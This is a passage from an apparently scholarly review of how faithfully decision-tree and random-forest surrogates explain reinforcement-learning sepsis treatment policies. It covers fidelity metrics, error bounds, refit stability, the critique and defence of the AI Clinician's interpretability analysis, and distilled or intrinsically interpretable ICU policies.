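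Both ways of counting are legitimate. Counting by windows estimates how often the surrogate would match the policy for patients like those in the database, while counting by rows measures how much of the policy it reproduces, including parts that few patients reach. Counting by windows also gives longer stays more weight, because a patient with a full 72-hour record contributes 18 windows and one who dies after 12 hours contributes three.

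Average fidelity can also be high when the surrogate describes one group of patients badly. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tested a linear surrogate of a neural network that predicted California house prices. The surrogate's fidelity stayed high in the tenth of the data with the highest incomes but fell to 0.289 in the tenth with the lowest, where the network's predictions were far from linear. Fidelity here measures how closely the surrogate's predicted prices fit the network's, so 0.289 is not a share of matching decisions. In sepsis, an obvious group to check is patients with SOFA scores above 15, for whom Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on their policy.

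Researchers can also decide in advance to count only the difficult states. Dmitruka and Freivalds collected states with at least one power line above 85% of its capacity, so that quiet periods would not dominate the tree. Similarly, a sepsis study could report fidelity separately for windows with low blood pressure or high lactate.

### How serious a mismatch is

Fidelity gives every mismatch the same weight, whatever its size. For example, vasopressor doses can be numbered from 0 for none to 4 for the highest band. A surrogate that is off by one level in 10% of windows and correct in the rest has a fidelity of 0.9. So does a surrogate that errs in the same windows but predicts no vasopressor where the policy gives the highest dose. The average error across all windows is 0.1 levels for the first surrogate and 0.4 for the second.

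Dose levels are a crude scale, because the bands differ in width and giving too little may do more harm than giving too much, or less. If the policy is built on Q-values, these offer another scale. Mern and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the two choices as

δ(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, h(s)),

the amount of expected reward that the policy's own estimates assign to the mismatch. With the Q-values of 9.0, 8.8 and 5.0 used earlier, predicting the second dose costs 0.2 and predicting the third costs 4.0. The average of δ over all test windows is a severity-weighted error. On the AI Clinician's scale, where survival is worth 100 and death −100, a loss of 4 points corresponds to roughly two percentage points of survival, leaving discounting aside.

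This measure relies on the policy's own estimates to judge how serious an error is. If the policy overestimates the value of a harmful treatment, a surrogate that wrongly predicts that treatment will seem to have made only a minor mistake. It is safer to report the error in dose levels as well, since that doesn't depend on the policy's estimates.

Where the mismatches occur also matters. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled into decision trees the networks that steer five simulated drones as they search a grid for targets and message each other. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. Of the mismatches, 68% occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% where another drone was close enough for a collision to be likely.

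Farooq and Iqbal then compared predictions based on the trees with 10,000 simulated runs of the networks. The trees predicted a 0.3% probability of a collision, and the networks collided in 0.2% of runs. The trees predicted a 43.8% probability of capturing all the targets, and the networks did so in 48.2% of runs. At the same fidelity, the trees were therefore a good guide to collisions but a weaker guide to target capture. A sepsis surrogate might likewise be accurate for stable patients and fail mostly for those whose vasopressor dose is rising.

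### Whole courses of treatment

A full record has 18 windows, so even a small mismatch rate per window can affect many patients. If mismatches are independent and the fidelity per window is f, the share of full records without any mismatch is f¹⁸. This share is about 40% for a fidelity of 0.95 and about 96% for 0.998, a score that researchers have reported for trees distilled from sepsis policies.

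Mismatches are unlikely to be independent, because a patient whom the surrogate gets wrong in one window will often look much the same four hours later. Without assuming independence, fidelity alone doesn't determine how many courses contain a mismatch. With 18 windows per course, a fidelity of 0.95 means an average of 0.9 mismatches per course. These could all fall in 5% of the courses, with 18 in each, or be spread over 90% of them, with one in each. Researchers can count the patients with at least one mismatch in the test data.

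The same count limits how far apart the surrogate and the policy could be in their results. Let survival bring a reward of 1 and death 0, so that the expected reward is the survival rate. Imagine treating each patient twice, once by the policy and once by the surrogate, with chance events turning out the same way both times. As long as the two choose the same treatments, the patient passes through the same states. The outcomes can differ only if there is a mismatch somewhere in the course. Therefore

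|survival under π − survival under h| ≤ P(at least one mismatch) ≤ Σₜ P(mismatch in window t) = 18ε,

where t runs over the 18 windows and ε is the average mismatch rate per window. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the general form, with the range of the total reward in place of 1 and any number of steps in place of 18.

At a fidelity of 0.998, survival rates under the surrogate and the policy can differ by at most 3.6 percentage points, but at 0.95 the limit is 90 points, which rules out almost nothing. Farooq and Iqbal had the same problem with their drones, whose runs last up to 200 steps. Their mismatch rate of 2.1% gave a bound of more than 4 on a probability, so they used simulation instead.

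The bound differs from the T²ε that Ross and colleagues derived because theirs counts every later mistake, while this one counts at most one death per patient. The factor of 18 can't be removed in general, because the loss is 18ε if every mismatch falls in a different patient and each one is fatal. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) treats tasks without a fixed end, where the worst-case loss grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the bound for 18 windows is much tighter.

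The middle term of the inequality is often more useful than 18ε. If a surrogate has a fidelity of 0.95 and all its mismatches occur in 10% of patients, the middle term shows that the survival rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, compared with a limit of 90 from 18ε.

All of these limits require the mismatch rate in the states that the policy itself would produce, which records of clinicians' care do not provide. Suppose a surrogate is wrong in 10% of windows in which a patient is on a vasopressor after little fluid, and in 0.1% of all other windows. If the first kind makes up 1% of the records, the mismatch rate is 0.2% and the fidelity is 0.998. If the policy, once in use, put patients in this condition in 20% of windows, that change alone would raise the mismatch rate to about 2.1% and the limit on the difference in survival from 3.6 to 37 percentage points.

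Foster and colleagues show that, with a suitable measure of error, collecting new states as DAgger does has no general advantage when two conditions hold: the imitator learns from courses of treatment that the original policy generated, and one of the candidate imitators is identical to that policy. Neither condition holds in sepsis, where the policy has treated no patients and a small tree is unlikely to be identical to a network. Researchers could reweight the recorded patients by importance sampling, but this has the same weakness as in off-policy evaluation.

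Good results also don't show that a surrogate matches the policy. In the power grid study, the tree kept the grid running for a full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network it imitated. Yet the tree's action differed from the network's top-ranked action in more than a fifth of the test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the likely reasons for the tree's better results include the network's incomplete training and its partly random choice of actions, whereas the tree always acts the same way in the same state.

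### Equal fidelity, different explanations

Suppose that a systolic pressure below 90 selects the same three of the ten patients as a mean arterial pressure below 65. CART calculates the same impurity for both splits, so it chooses between them by column order or a random number. Both trees have a fidelity of 0.9, and no test on these ten windows can show which variable the policy uses.

Confusing two measures of blood pressure would do little harm, but confusing other pairs of variables could mislead clinicians. The SOFA score rises when a patient is on norepinephrine, so a tree might split on SOFA when the policy depends on the current norepinephrine dose. A clinician would read a split on SOFA as "treat the sicker patients" but a split on the dose as "continue what the doctors have started".

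Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still use entirely different variables from the model. To test how much this affects people, they built a model that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or reoffend, and made it use race and gender, which law students had said it should not use. They then constructed three explanations of the model, with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%, and showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of the explanations.

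| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation without any of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with relevant criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is too large for fidelity to explain. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed these explanations to mislead, but an algorithm could produce similar ones by accident from hospital data, where many variables are correlated.

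The power grid study may be a case of this. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input to see how much the decisions depended on it. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mainly on how the grid was connected. They think operators, who reason about connections themselves, may find the tree easier to check, but warn that its rules may fail when the same connections carry different loads. They also point out that shuffling is a less reliable guide when inputs are correlated.

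Refitting a surrogate shows how much of its structure is due to chance. In *Approximation Trees* (2018), Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distilled random forests into trees using artificial cases made by adding small random changes to real ones. At each split, their program estimates whether a fresh batch of cases would lead to the same choice, and generates more cases if it is uncertain. In a simulation with five variables, they distilled the same forest 100 times. The trees all had the same structure when the program could generate up to a million cases per split. With lower limits the structure varied, but fidelity, the trees' agreement with the forest, was about 95% and hardly changed with the number of cases, so fidelity alone would not have revealed that the trees differed.

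Zhou and colleagues also used an 88-question depression survey answered by 836 people. They reduced the survey to a tree that requires answers to at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. Even with up to 500,000 artificial cases per split, only 86 of 100 refits produced the same tree. The AI Clinician's 17,083 training admissions contain at most about 307,000 windows, so recorded windows alone may not be enough to choose reliably between two variables that split the data almost equally well. A researcher can generate artificial patients and run the policy on them, but some of those patients may be impossible.

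Zhou and colleagues argue that if the tree replaces the original model, its partly accidental structure may not matter, because the tree makes the decisions. But if people use the tree to learn about the original model, its structure has to be reproducible. Zhou and colleagues' procedure keeps the original model fixed, however. Retraining the sepsis policy on a different sample of patients could change both the policy and the tree.

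Researchers have measured stability in several ways. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) compares pairs of refitted trees and counts the share of corresponding nodes that test the same variable at the same threshold. This measure is strict, since it counts cuts at 64 and 65 as different even if they sort every patient identically. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) checks whether the refitted trees divide the cases into the same groups. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports how often each variable is chosen for a given split and how its threshold varies when it is. This is probably the most informative measure for a clinician. If 95 of 100 refits split first on blood pressure, at thresholds from 62 to 68, a clinician could rely on the choice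 of variable but not on the exact threshold.

A stable tree can still split on the wrong variable, if the same correlated variable is chosen in every fit. One way to check for this is to change one variable on its own and compare how the outputs of the policy and the surrogate change. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, apply this idea during fitting by choosing the surrogate with the smallest error under the worst small shift in the inputs. If that error is at most ε on average, the surrogate's and the model's responses to a small change in one variable differ by at most 2ε on average.

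They also tested their method on models whose rules they knew. On the bail data, a standard method recovered an average of 4.4 of the model's rules, and theirs recovered 6.2. A sepsis researcher could run the same kind of test by writing a policy with known rules, applying it to the recorded windows, and checking whether the surrogate recovers those rules.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies that behave identically in their original environment, although an analysis of the networks attributes their decisions to different inputs. When conditions change, the policies act differently from one another. A surrogate fitted to their original decisions would be the same for all of them, so it could not show which inputs any one of them uses.

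### Size against fidelity

Larger trees usually match the policy better, up to a point. In the drone study, fidelity was 91.2% at a maximum depth of 10, 95.4% at 12, 97.9% at 15 and 98.3% at 20. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes (tests) at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. At ten seconds per test, reading a depth-15 tree would take about five hours.

A tree of that size can still explain single decisions, because no case passes through more than 15 tests, but it is far too large to serve as a global explanation. Farooq and Iqbal recommend that auditors extract the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. For a sepsis policy, the equivalent might be the branches that end in the highest vasopressor doses.

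Better inputs can raise fidelity without making the tree deeper. The depth-15 trees matched the networks 78.2% of the time using only the 14 raw measurements available to each drone. Farooq and Iqbal reached 97.9% at the same depth by adding quantities such as the distance to the nearest target. In sepsis, adding the change in lactate since the previous window might also raise fidelity if the policy responds to trends.

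More nodes don't always improve the match. In the power grid study, a random forest with 190,628 nodes matched the network's preferred action 63.3% of the time, less often than the tree with 199 nodes. The training data contained three actions for each state, drawn at random from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest combined these actions, while the small tree predicted the most common one.

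The original model can also be trained to be easier to imitate, though the explanation is then no longer purely post-hoc. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) penalizes a network during training if small trees cannot reproduce its predictions. On critical care data, the resulting tree had a fidelity of 0.900. A heavier penalty would push this towards 1 but make the network less accurate, and a network that matched its tree perfectly would have no advantage over it.

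### What to report

A test at another hospital is the closest substitute for testing on the policy's own states, since it at least changes the mix of patients. Lakkaraju and colleagues used patients from one California county to explain a network that predicts diabetes, then measured fidelity on patients from another. Fidelity fell from 0.83 to 0.68 for an explanation made with SHAP, a method related to LIME, and from 0.79 to 0.61 for a set of rules from another standard method. It fell from 0.84 to 0.78 for the best version of their own method. The AI Clinician's developers had records from 128 other intensive care units, so a similar test is feasible in sepsis, although clinicians treated those patients too.

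Besides the surrogate's fidelity and size, a study should therefore state:

- the baseline, meaning the fidelity of the best constant prediction on the same windows, preferably with kappa;
- the recall of each treatment, together with the number of windows in which the policy chose it, because a recall of 50% means little if it rests on four windows;
- the severity-weighted error, in dose levels and in Q-values, and the share of patients with at least one mismatch;
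- the fidelity at a hospital whose records played no part in training either the policy or the surrogate;
- the stability over refits, meaning how often each of the top splits uses the same variable when the researchers refit the surrogate to new draws of patients, and again when they retrain the policy.

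## The random-forest explanation of the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician's policy can be written as a table of 750 patient states, but a doctor would not recognize those states. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, nevertheless call its treatment decisions "clinically interpretable". Their evidence is a set of random forests that predict when the policy would give each drug. Critics challenged this analysis within four months, and the developers conceded part of the criticism in their reply.

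### What the forests predict

The analysis appears in the article's supplement. Komorowski's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning approaches to optimise the management of patients with sepsis* (2019), describes it in nearly the same words and adds detail. He used the records on which the developers had tested the policy, from 128 American intensive care units. For each window, four separate forests predicted whether the clinicians gave a vasopressor, whether the policy would have given one, whether the clinicians gave fluid, and whether the policy would have given it. Any dose above zero counted as giving the treatment.

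Each forest made its predictions from the patient variables, excluding the current dose of the drug it was predicting. The clinicians' forests had to exclude that dose because it would reveal the answer.

Komorowski then ranked the variables by permutation importance. He tested each tree on its out-of-bag windows, the ones left out of its random draw, and measured the error before and after shuffling one variable's values between those windows. A variable's importance is the resulting increase in error, averaged over all the trees.

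The two-test tree from the invented example matches the policy in all ten windows. Randomly shuffling the pressures makes it wrong in 3.9 of the ten windows on average, and shuffling the lactates makes it wrong in 1.5. Pressure therefore has an importance of 39 percentage points and lactate 15, or 72% and 28% of the total. The impurity scores for the same tree were 64% and 36%, so a variable's share depends on the scoring method.

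Komorowski plots the scores and names three variables in the text: lactate, mean blood pressure and urine output. He concludes that the policy's suggestions "relied primarily on sensible clinical and biological parameters". He also repeated the analysis on 3,539 admissions to 11 intensive care units in England, but only for vasopressors, because those records lacked fluid doses. In these admissions, blood pressure and severity of illness were the main predictors of both the clinicians' and the policy's choices.

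His account gives no fidelity for any of the forests. This is a serious omission because an importance score describes the forest, and it describes the policy only to the extent that the two match. For vasopressors, always predicting "no" matches the policy 70% of the time. Clinicians in the Boston database gave some fluid in about 77% of windows, so a forest could predict their fluid decisions fairly well by always answering "yes". Even if no variable improved much on these constant predictions, the importance ranking would still have a top variable.

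The out-of-bag windows may also be too easy to predict, because forests usually sample individual windows rather than whole patients. The forest can then use age and weight to match a window to others from the same patient in its training data, which would inflate the importance of both variables.

### The criticism and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) called the interpretability analysis "misleading at best" in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They argued that the forests show only which factors separate the policy's decisions from the clinicians', not why the policy chooses a dose.

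To illustrate this, they imagined a "policy-X" that copies the clinicians for patients with a low or moderate comorbidity index (a score for other illnesses) and withdraws treatment from patients with a high one. They said the forests would identify the factors behind the comorbidity index but would not explain why policy-X treats the remaining patients as it does.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the separate importance plots for the clinicians and the policy. They argued that the two plots should be practically identical and that any difference comes from the randomness in building a forest. Finally, they pointed out that a ranking over all patients and times cannot explain an individual dose, even if the analysis is otherwise correct.

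The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in March with *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agree that the method offers no interpretability for an individual patient, but reject the complaint about the plots. They argue that the clinicians and the policy sometimes make different decisions, so forests that predict those decisions should differ too. A small table in the reply illustrates this with four windows, in which the doctors' answer and the policy's are no/yes, yes/yes, no/no and yes/no.

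They don't dispute the claim that the method reveals what contributes to the discrepancy between the two policies. They write that this "was the intended purpose", and they think policy-X illustrates very well why the method is appropriate. They add that explainability was not the article's main result and ask for suggestions of better methods.

### Whether the forests explain the disagreement

Jeter and colleagues seem to have had in mind a single forest that predicts whether a clinician or the policy made a given decision. Their argument about the plots would then be right, because the same variables would distinguish the two sets of decisions in either direction. But the caption they quote from the supplement describes predicting whether the drugs were given under one policy and whether they should have been given under the other. The thesis and the reply describe the same thing. The two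 plots come from forests with different targets, so they can legitimately differ. A forest trained on policy-X would also pick up the clinical variables that guide that policy's treatment of ordinary patients.

The developers' reply is therefore right about the plots but wrong to accept that the forests explain the discrepancy. To explain it, a forest would need to predict whether the two policies disagree, which in the reply's table means separating the first and last windows from the middle two. Nobody trained such a forest, and comparing two rankings is a poor substitute. Suppose clinicians give a vasopressor when blood pressure is below 65 mm Hg, the policy gives one when it is below 75, and nothing else affects either decision. Both rankings will put blood pressure first and give every other variable zero importance, yet the two policies disagree about every patient between 65 and 75.

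Putting numbers on policy-X shows what a comparison of rankings can and can't reveal. Say that pressure is low in 20% of windows, that half of all windows belong to patients with a high comorbidity index, and that the two are unrelated. The clinicians give a vasopressor whenever pressure is low. Policy-X does the same but leaves out patients with a high index. Add a policy-Y, which treats low pressure only in patients with a high index. If the forests match all three policies perfectly, shuffling a variable changes the following shares of decisions:

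| Policy | Gives a vasopressor when | Pressure shuffled | Comorbidity index shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' policy | pressure is low | 32% | 0% |
| Policy-X | pressure is low and index is not high | 16% | 10% |
| Policy-Y | pressure is low and index is high | 16% | 10% |

The two rankings would show that the comorbidity index matters under policy-X and not under the clinicians' policy, so the developers are right to that extent that policy-X supports their method. But policy-X and policy-Y have identical scores, although one denies vasopressors to the patients with the most other illnesses and the other gives them only to those patients. The developers present it as an advantage that the scores cover decisions both to give a drug and to withhold it, but a doctor could not tell from the scores whether a policy withholds treatment from patients with many illnesses.

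The complaint about randomness is still partly valid. Two forests trained on the same target will give slightly different scores, and correlated variables make this worse. The records contain systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, and the mean is roughly a third of the systolic plus two thirds of the diastolic. If only the mean is shuffled, a forest can still get much of the same information from the other two, so the score for mean pressure will understate how much the forest depends on blood pressure. How importance is divided among the three also depends partly on chance.

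Neither the thesis nor the reply reports how much the scores vary when the forests are refitted. With records from 79,073 admissions, the variation is probably small for the leading variables, but readers can't tell whether a difference of a few places further down the ranking is meaningful.

Retraining the policy could change the ranking of variables more than refitting the forest would. Komorowski compared five randomly chosen versions of the AI Clinician out of 500 and found that each recommended a different mix of doses. He concluded that the optimal treatment depends on how the states are defined. The forests explain only the chosen version. If another version, trained on records from the same hospital, produced a different ranking, the original ranking would reflect one clustering more than how to treat sepsis.

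### What the forests leave out

The forests reduce each drug's five dose levels to two, given or not given. Together, they can distinguish only four groups among the policy's 25 actions, and the group in which both drugs are given contains 16 of the 25. A window with 30 mL of fluid and a window with 900 mL both count as "fluid given". The clinical question for fluids is usually how much to give, and the forests leave out most of that information.

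In the English data, clinicians gave vasopressors in about 52% of windows and the policy recommended them in about 50%, though not necessarily the same ones. But the policy recommended one of the two highest dose bands in 24% of windows, while clinicians gave such doses in only 10%. A doctor would want to know which patients the policy recommends these high doses for, and a forest that predicts only whether the drug is given cannot show this. Komorowski could have trained the forests on the five dose levels instead.

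The clusters also make the forest's importance scores harder to interpret. A measurement can change the AI Clinician's recommendation only by moving the patient into a cluster with a different dose. The developers formed the clusters before the program learned any treatments, and they scaled the variables to give them similar weight, so the boundaries between clusters reflect how similar patients are overall, whether or not that similarity is related to their need for a drug. A variable's importance in the forest combines its influence on cluster assignment with the differences in treatment between clusters.

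Komorowski separately measured how much each variable influenced cluster assignment. For each variable, he deleted half of the values at random and counted how many windows still fell into the correct cluster. The variables with the largest effect were total fluid output, the fluid given in the current window, the white blood cell count, chloride and sodium. Systolic pressure came seventh, and neither lactate nor mean arterial pressure was in the top ten.

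This doesn't contradict the forests, because a patient can change clusters and keep the same dose. But a reader told only that the policy relies on lactate, blood pressure and urine output would not expect chloride to affect so strongly which row of the table applies. The cluster assignments are also sensitive to missing values. When Komorowski deleted 10% of all values at random, 28% of windows moved to a different cluster, and with 20% deleted, 43% did.

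Komorowski removed the current fluid dose, which is second on that list, from the fluid forests. The policy's inputs include the current doses of both drugs, so its recommendation may depend partly on what the clinicians are already doing. Removing the current dose makes the policy's forest comparable with the clinicians' forest, but also removes the most direct sign of any such dependence.

Other variables still carry some information about the current dose. The cumulative fluid balance includes the fluid just given, and a high rank for SOFA in a vasopressor forest would be as ambiguous as a split on SOFA in a tree. Training the policy's forest with and without the current dose would help show how closely the policy follows the treatment already under way.

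### Explaining one recommendation

Jeter and colleagues' point about individual doses holds however one reads the caption. For example, the system suggests norepinephrine for the woman whose mean arterial pressure is 68 mm Hg. If her lactate is normal and her urine output adequate, the suggestion must come from something else, and a clinician cannot tell from the ranking what that is.

In the thesis, Komorowski proposed another kind of explanation for single decisions. The program would find the 500 recorded windows most similar to the patient's, sort them into ten groups by the dose given, and show the mortality in each group. If mortality was lowest near the recommended dose, the doctor might have more confidence in the recommendation. Komorowski describes his example as cherry-picked and notes that the method judges a single dose, whereas the policy is meant to optimize a whole course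 of treatment. The method also doesn't show which of the woman's measurements led to the suggestion. It offers evidence about whether the dose is good, but that evidence is weak if doctors gave higher doses to patients who were already more likely to die.

He also suggested telling doctors how often clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment in the same state. In 237 of the 750 states, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. The frequency would be easy to display and would warn a doctor that a recommendation is unusual, but it would not explain why the treatment was recommended.

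### What the ranking can reveal

A ranking can expose a policy that depends on something absurd. If the hour of admission were an input and ranked first, the developers would know that something had gone wrong. But this is a weak test for the AI Clinician. Nearly all of its 48 variables are measurements that doctors use, so almost any ranking would have put sensible ones at the top.

The developers could have made the test harder to pass by saying beforehand which results would worry them, such as a high rank for the variable for previous intensive care admission. They could also have added a column of random numbers to the inputs, since a variable that scores no higher than that column has no demonstrable effect on the forest.

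A variable with a low score can still cause harm. If a variable can affect the decision in only 1% of windows, shuffling it changes at most 1% of decisions, even if all of those changes are dangerous. A policy that withheld vasopressors from a small group of patients for a bad reason could therefore produce a ranking that raises no concern.

The ranking is more useful as a guide to further tests. If a variable has much higher importance for the policy than for the clinicians, developers can raise and lower it in patient records and see whether the recommended dose goes up or down. They can test the policy itself, because getting the AI Clinician's recommendation only requires finding the nearest cluster and looking up its row. For the same reason, they could shuffle the policy's own inputs and skip the forest, which would remove the doubt about the forest's fidelity to the policy.

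Outside researchers could run these tests too. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page links to the code for building the policy, and researchers can apply for access to the Boston records. They could not fully repeat the thesis's random-forest analysis of the American database, because only a subset of that database is public.

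## Decision trees distilled from neural-network sepsis policies, and policies built simple

The random forests that predicted the AI Clinician's choices had no reported fidelity score. Lan and colleagues report a nearly perfect one, 0.998 or more, for the small decision trees they distilled from neural-network sepsis policies. If a small tree makes almost all the same decisions as the network, a hospital could use the tree instead. Lan and colleagues presented versions of the work at two workshops of NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Both versions, one of which is *Black Box to Bedside* by Lan, Yu and Charles, have the same figures.

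### The networks and their trees

Lan and colleagues first trained deep Q-networks on MIMIC-III. Their baseline network chose the clinicians' treatment in 23.1% of decisions. They then tried ensembles, which combine several networks, and a behavior cloning penalty, which penalizes a network during training for departing from what clinicians did. A common form of this penalty makes the training loss

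[Q(s, a) − y]² − λ ln p(a | s),

where a is the treatment the clinicians gave, y is the usual Q-learning target, p(a | s) is the probability of a when softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, this is ordinary deep Q-learning. If λ is very large, the network simply learns to predict what clinicians do. The penalized network agreed with clinicians in 90.6% of decisions, and Lan and colleagues report that the policy's estimated value did not fall. Their abstracts do not give the form or strength of the penalty.

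They distilled the networks into trees in the three ways described earlier, by fitting the chosen treatment, the probabilities or the Q-values. They call one of these methods greedy, presumably meaning that the tree copies the network's top choice. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) uses the word in that sense. The choice of target made a large difference in the Atari experiments, so if the 0.998 covers all three methods, the networks' policies were probably very simple, at least in the states tested.

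The abstracts describe the trees as shallow and human-readable but do not give their depth, number of leaves or splits. They also omit how often the networks chose each treatment, which windows served as the test set, and which network each tree copies. Without the treatment frequencies, readers can't compare the trees' fidelity with that of a constant prediction. The network each tree copies matters because the baseline network's policy differs from clinicians' choices in about three decisions out of four, while the penalized network's policy is close to existing practice.

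### Agreement and fidelity together

If a tree copies the penalized network, and the tree's agreement with the network was measured on the same windows as the network's agreement with clinicians, then the tree differs from the network in at most 0.2% of windows and matches clinicians in 90.4% to 90.8%. Counted by window, the tree would mostly describe what clinicians already do.

The tree also captures most of the network's departures from the clinicians. The network departs from them in 9.4% of windows, and the tree matches the network in at least 97.9% of those windows, even if all the tree's mismatches fall there. But a reader can't tell from the tree where the departures are, because each leaf shows only the policy's choice. Lan and colleagues could solve this by printing the clinicians' most common choice next to the policy's choice in every leaf.

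Some of the policy's departures from clinicians' choices may have nothing to do with survival. If clinicians in one leaf gave a low dose of norepinephrine 90% of the time and a higher dose 10% of the time, a policy that always gives the low dose agrees with them in 90% of windows. The other 10% reflect differences between doctors or patients that the tree doesn't capture. To check whether Q-learning added anything, researchers could fit a tree of the same size directly to the clinicians' treatments. If that tree chose the same dose as the distilled tree in nearly every leaf, Q-learning would have done little more than find the most common treatment.

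The penalized network's agreement of 0.906 with clinicians is surprisingly high. Clinicians in the Boston database gave no fluid in about 23% of windows, and each of the AI Clinician's four nonzero fluid bands holds about 19%. If Lan and colleagues used the same grid, a policy that always chose the same pair of doses could match the clinicians at most about 23% of the time, and the baseline network did no better than that. Given how much doctors disagree about these doses, predicting the exact band of both drugs nine times out of ten from vital signs and blood tests would be remarkable.

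If the network's inputs include the doses given in the same window, as the AI Clinician's do, a shallow tree could match the network almost perfectly and agree with the clinicians just by reading those doses. A tree needs three levels of tests to separate the five fluid levels and three more to separate the vasopressor levels, so six levels and 25 leaves would be enough. Such a tree would only recommend the doses the patient is already getting. The published figures neither confirm nor exclude this, but the top few splits of one tree would probably show whether it is true.

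High agreement may also mean that a network has copied something harmful. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, use the term "toxic mimicry" for policies that reproduce patterns such as withdrawing treatment when patients move to comfort care. They altered measurements in MIMIC-III records and compared the resulting doses with the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. One policy lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, which contradicts the guidelines. They argue that the usual scores can't detect this because they measure how well a policy imitates clinicians. A faithful tree that splits on lactate might reveal it.

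### Trees for ventilators and rules from a Q-network

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2024) also built readable policies for mechanical ventilation in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*. Using 10,739 episodes of ventilation from MIMIC-III, they trained trees that choose three ventilator settings every four hours: the volume of each breath, the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out, and the share of oxygen in the gas. The trees are the policy, so there is no fidelity to measure, but Lee and colleagues compared them with a network trained on the same data.

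Lee and colleagues took their algorithm from *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) and added a limit on tree depth. Each leaf holds a Q-value for every action, and the algorithm updates these values from recorded steps, much as in deep Q-learning. It splits a leaf only if it estimates that the split would raise the policy's future reward enough. Roth and colleagues point out that earlier methods tried to represent the Q-values accurately, which made the trees larger than they needed to be.

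The reward was the rise in the patient's blood oxygen saturation while it was below 95%, minus penalties for large breaths and for giving 60% oxygen or more, since both can injure the lungs. To test a policy, Lee and colleagues simulated each patient's course. They predicted each next state by averaging what happened next to similar patients on similar settings, giving closer matches more weight.

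| Policy | Episodes ending at 95% saturation or above | Steps with large breaths | Steps with 60% oxygen or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 98.1% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| Network | 99.9% | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree of depth 5 | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree of depth 5, trained without penalties | 100% | 0.9% | 99.3% |

The trees trained with penalties do almost as well as the network, but Lee and colleagues still see a "cost of interpretability". Among patients whose saturation ended below 95%, saturation rose by an average of 0.63 points under the network and fell by an average of 1.87 under the tree of depth 5. But these averages cover very few patients. The test set, a fifth of the data, has about 2,150 episodes. If Lee and colleagues simulated each one once, the averages cover about three patients under the network and six under the tree. A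 better reason for concern is that the penalized trees never give high oxygen, which some patients need.

Because the trees are readable, Lee and colleagues could spot questionable rules. Their depth-4 tree relies heavily on the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood and splits patients at 19.5 and 92.1 mm Hg, although clinicians adjust ventilators to keep that pressure in a very different range. Other rules made more sense. When carbon dioxide is extremely high, the tree raises the pressure in the lungs only if systolic blood pressure is at least 96 mm Hg, which fits the fact that pressure in the chest can impede the return of blood to the heart.

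Rules taken from a network can also become part of a new policy. In *Delphi*, Tao, Qin and colleagues train a deep Q-network on sepsis records and extract if-then rules from its decisions. They discard rules with a frequency below 0.03 in the data and use the gradients of the Q-values to find which measurements most affect each decision. They then add rules from clinical guidelines.

A rule in Delphi can apply partially. In Tao and colleagues' example, a rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose when mean arterial pressure is low and lactate is high. A patient with a pressure of 55 mm Hg and a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L scores 0.9 for the pressure condition and 0.7 for the lactate condition. The product, 0.63, measures how well the rule fits the patient. Multiplying it by the rule's learned weight of 0.8 gives a support of 0.504. Delphi then combines the support from the rules with the network's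 Q-values and picks a treatment.

A doctor can therefore see which rules supported a recommendation, but the network's Q-values can outweigh those rules. The frequency threshold could also exclude rules for rare emergencies.

### Using the tree instead of the network

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her main argument is that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. The explanation is therefore wrong for some cases, and users may not know which. Keeping both also means checking two models for errors. Rudin added that when the data consist of meaningful variables, as hospital records largely do, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones.

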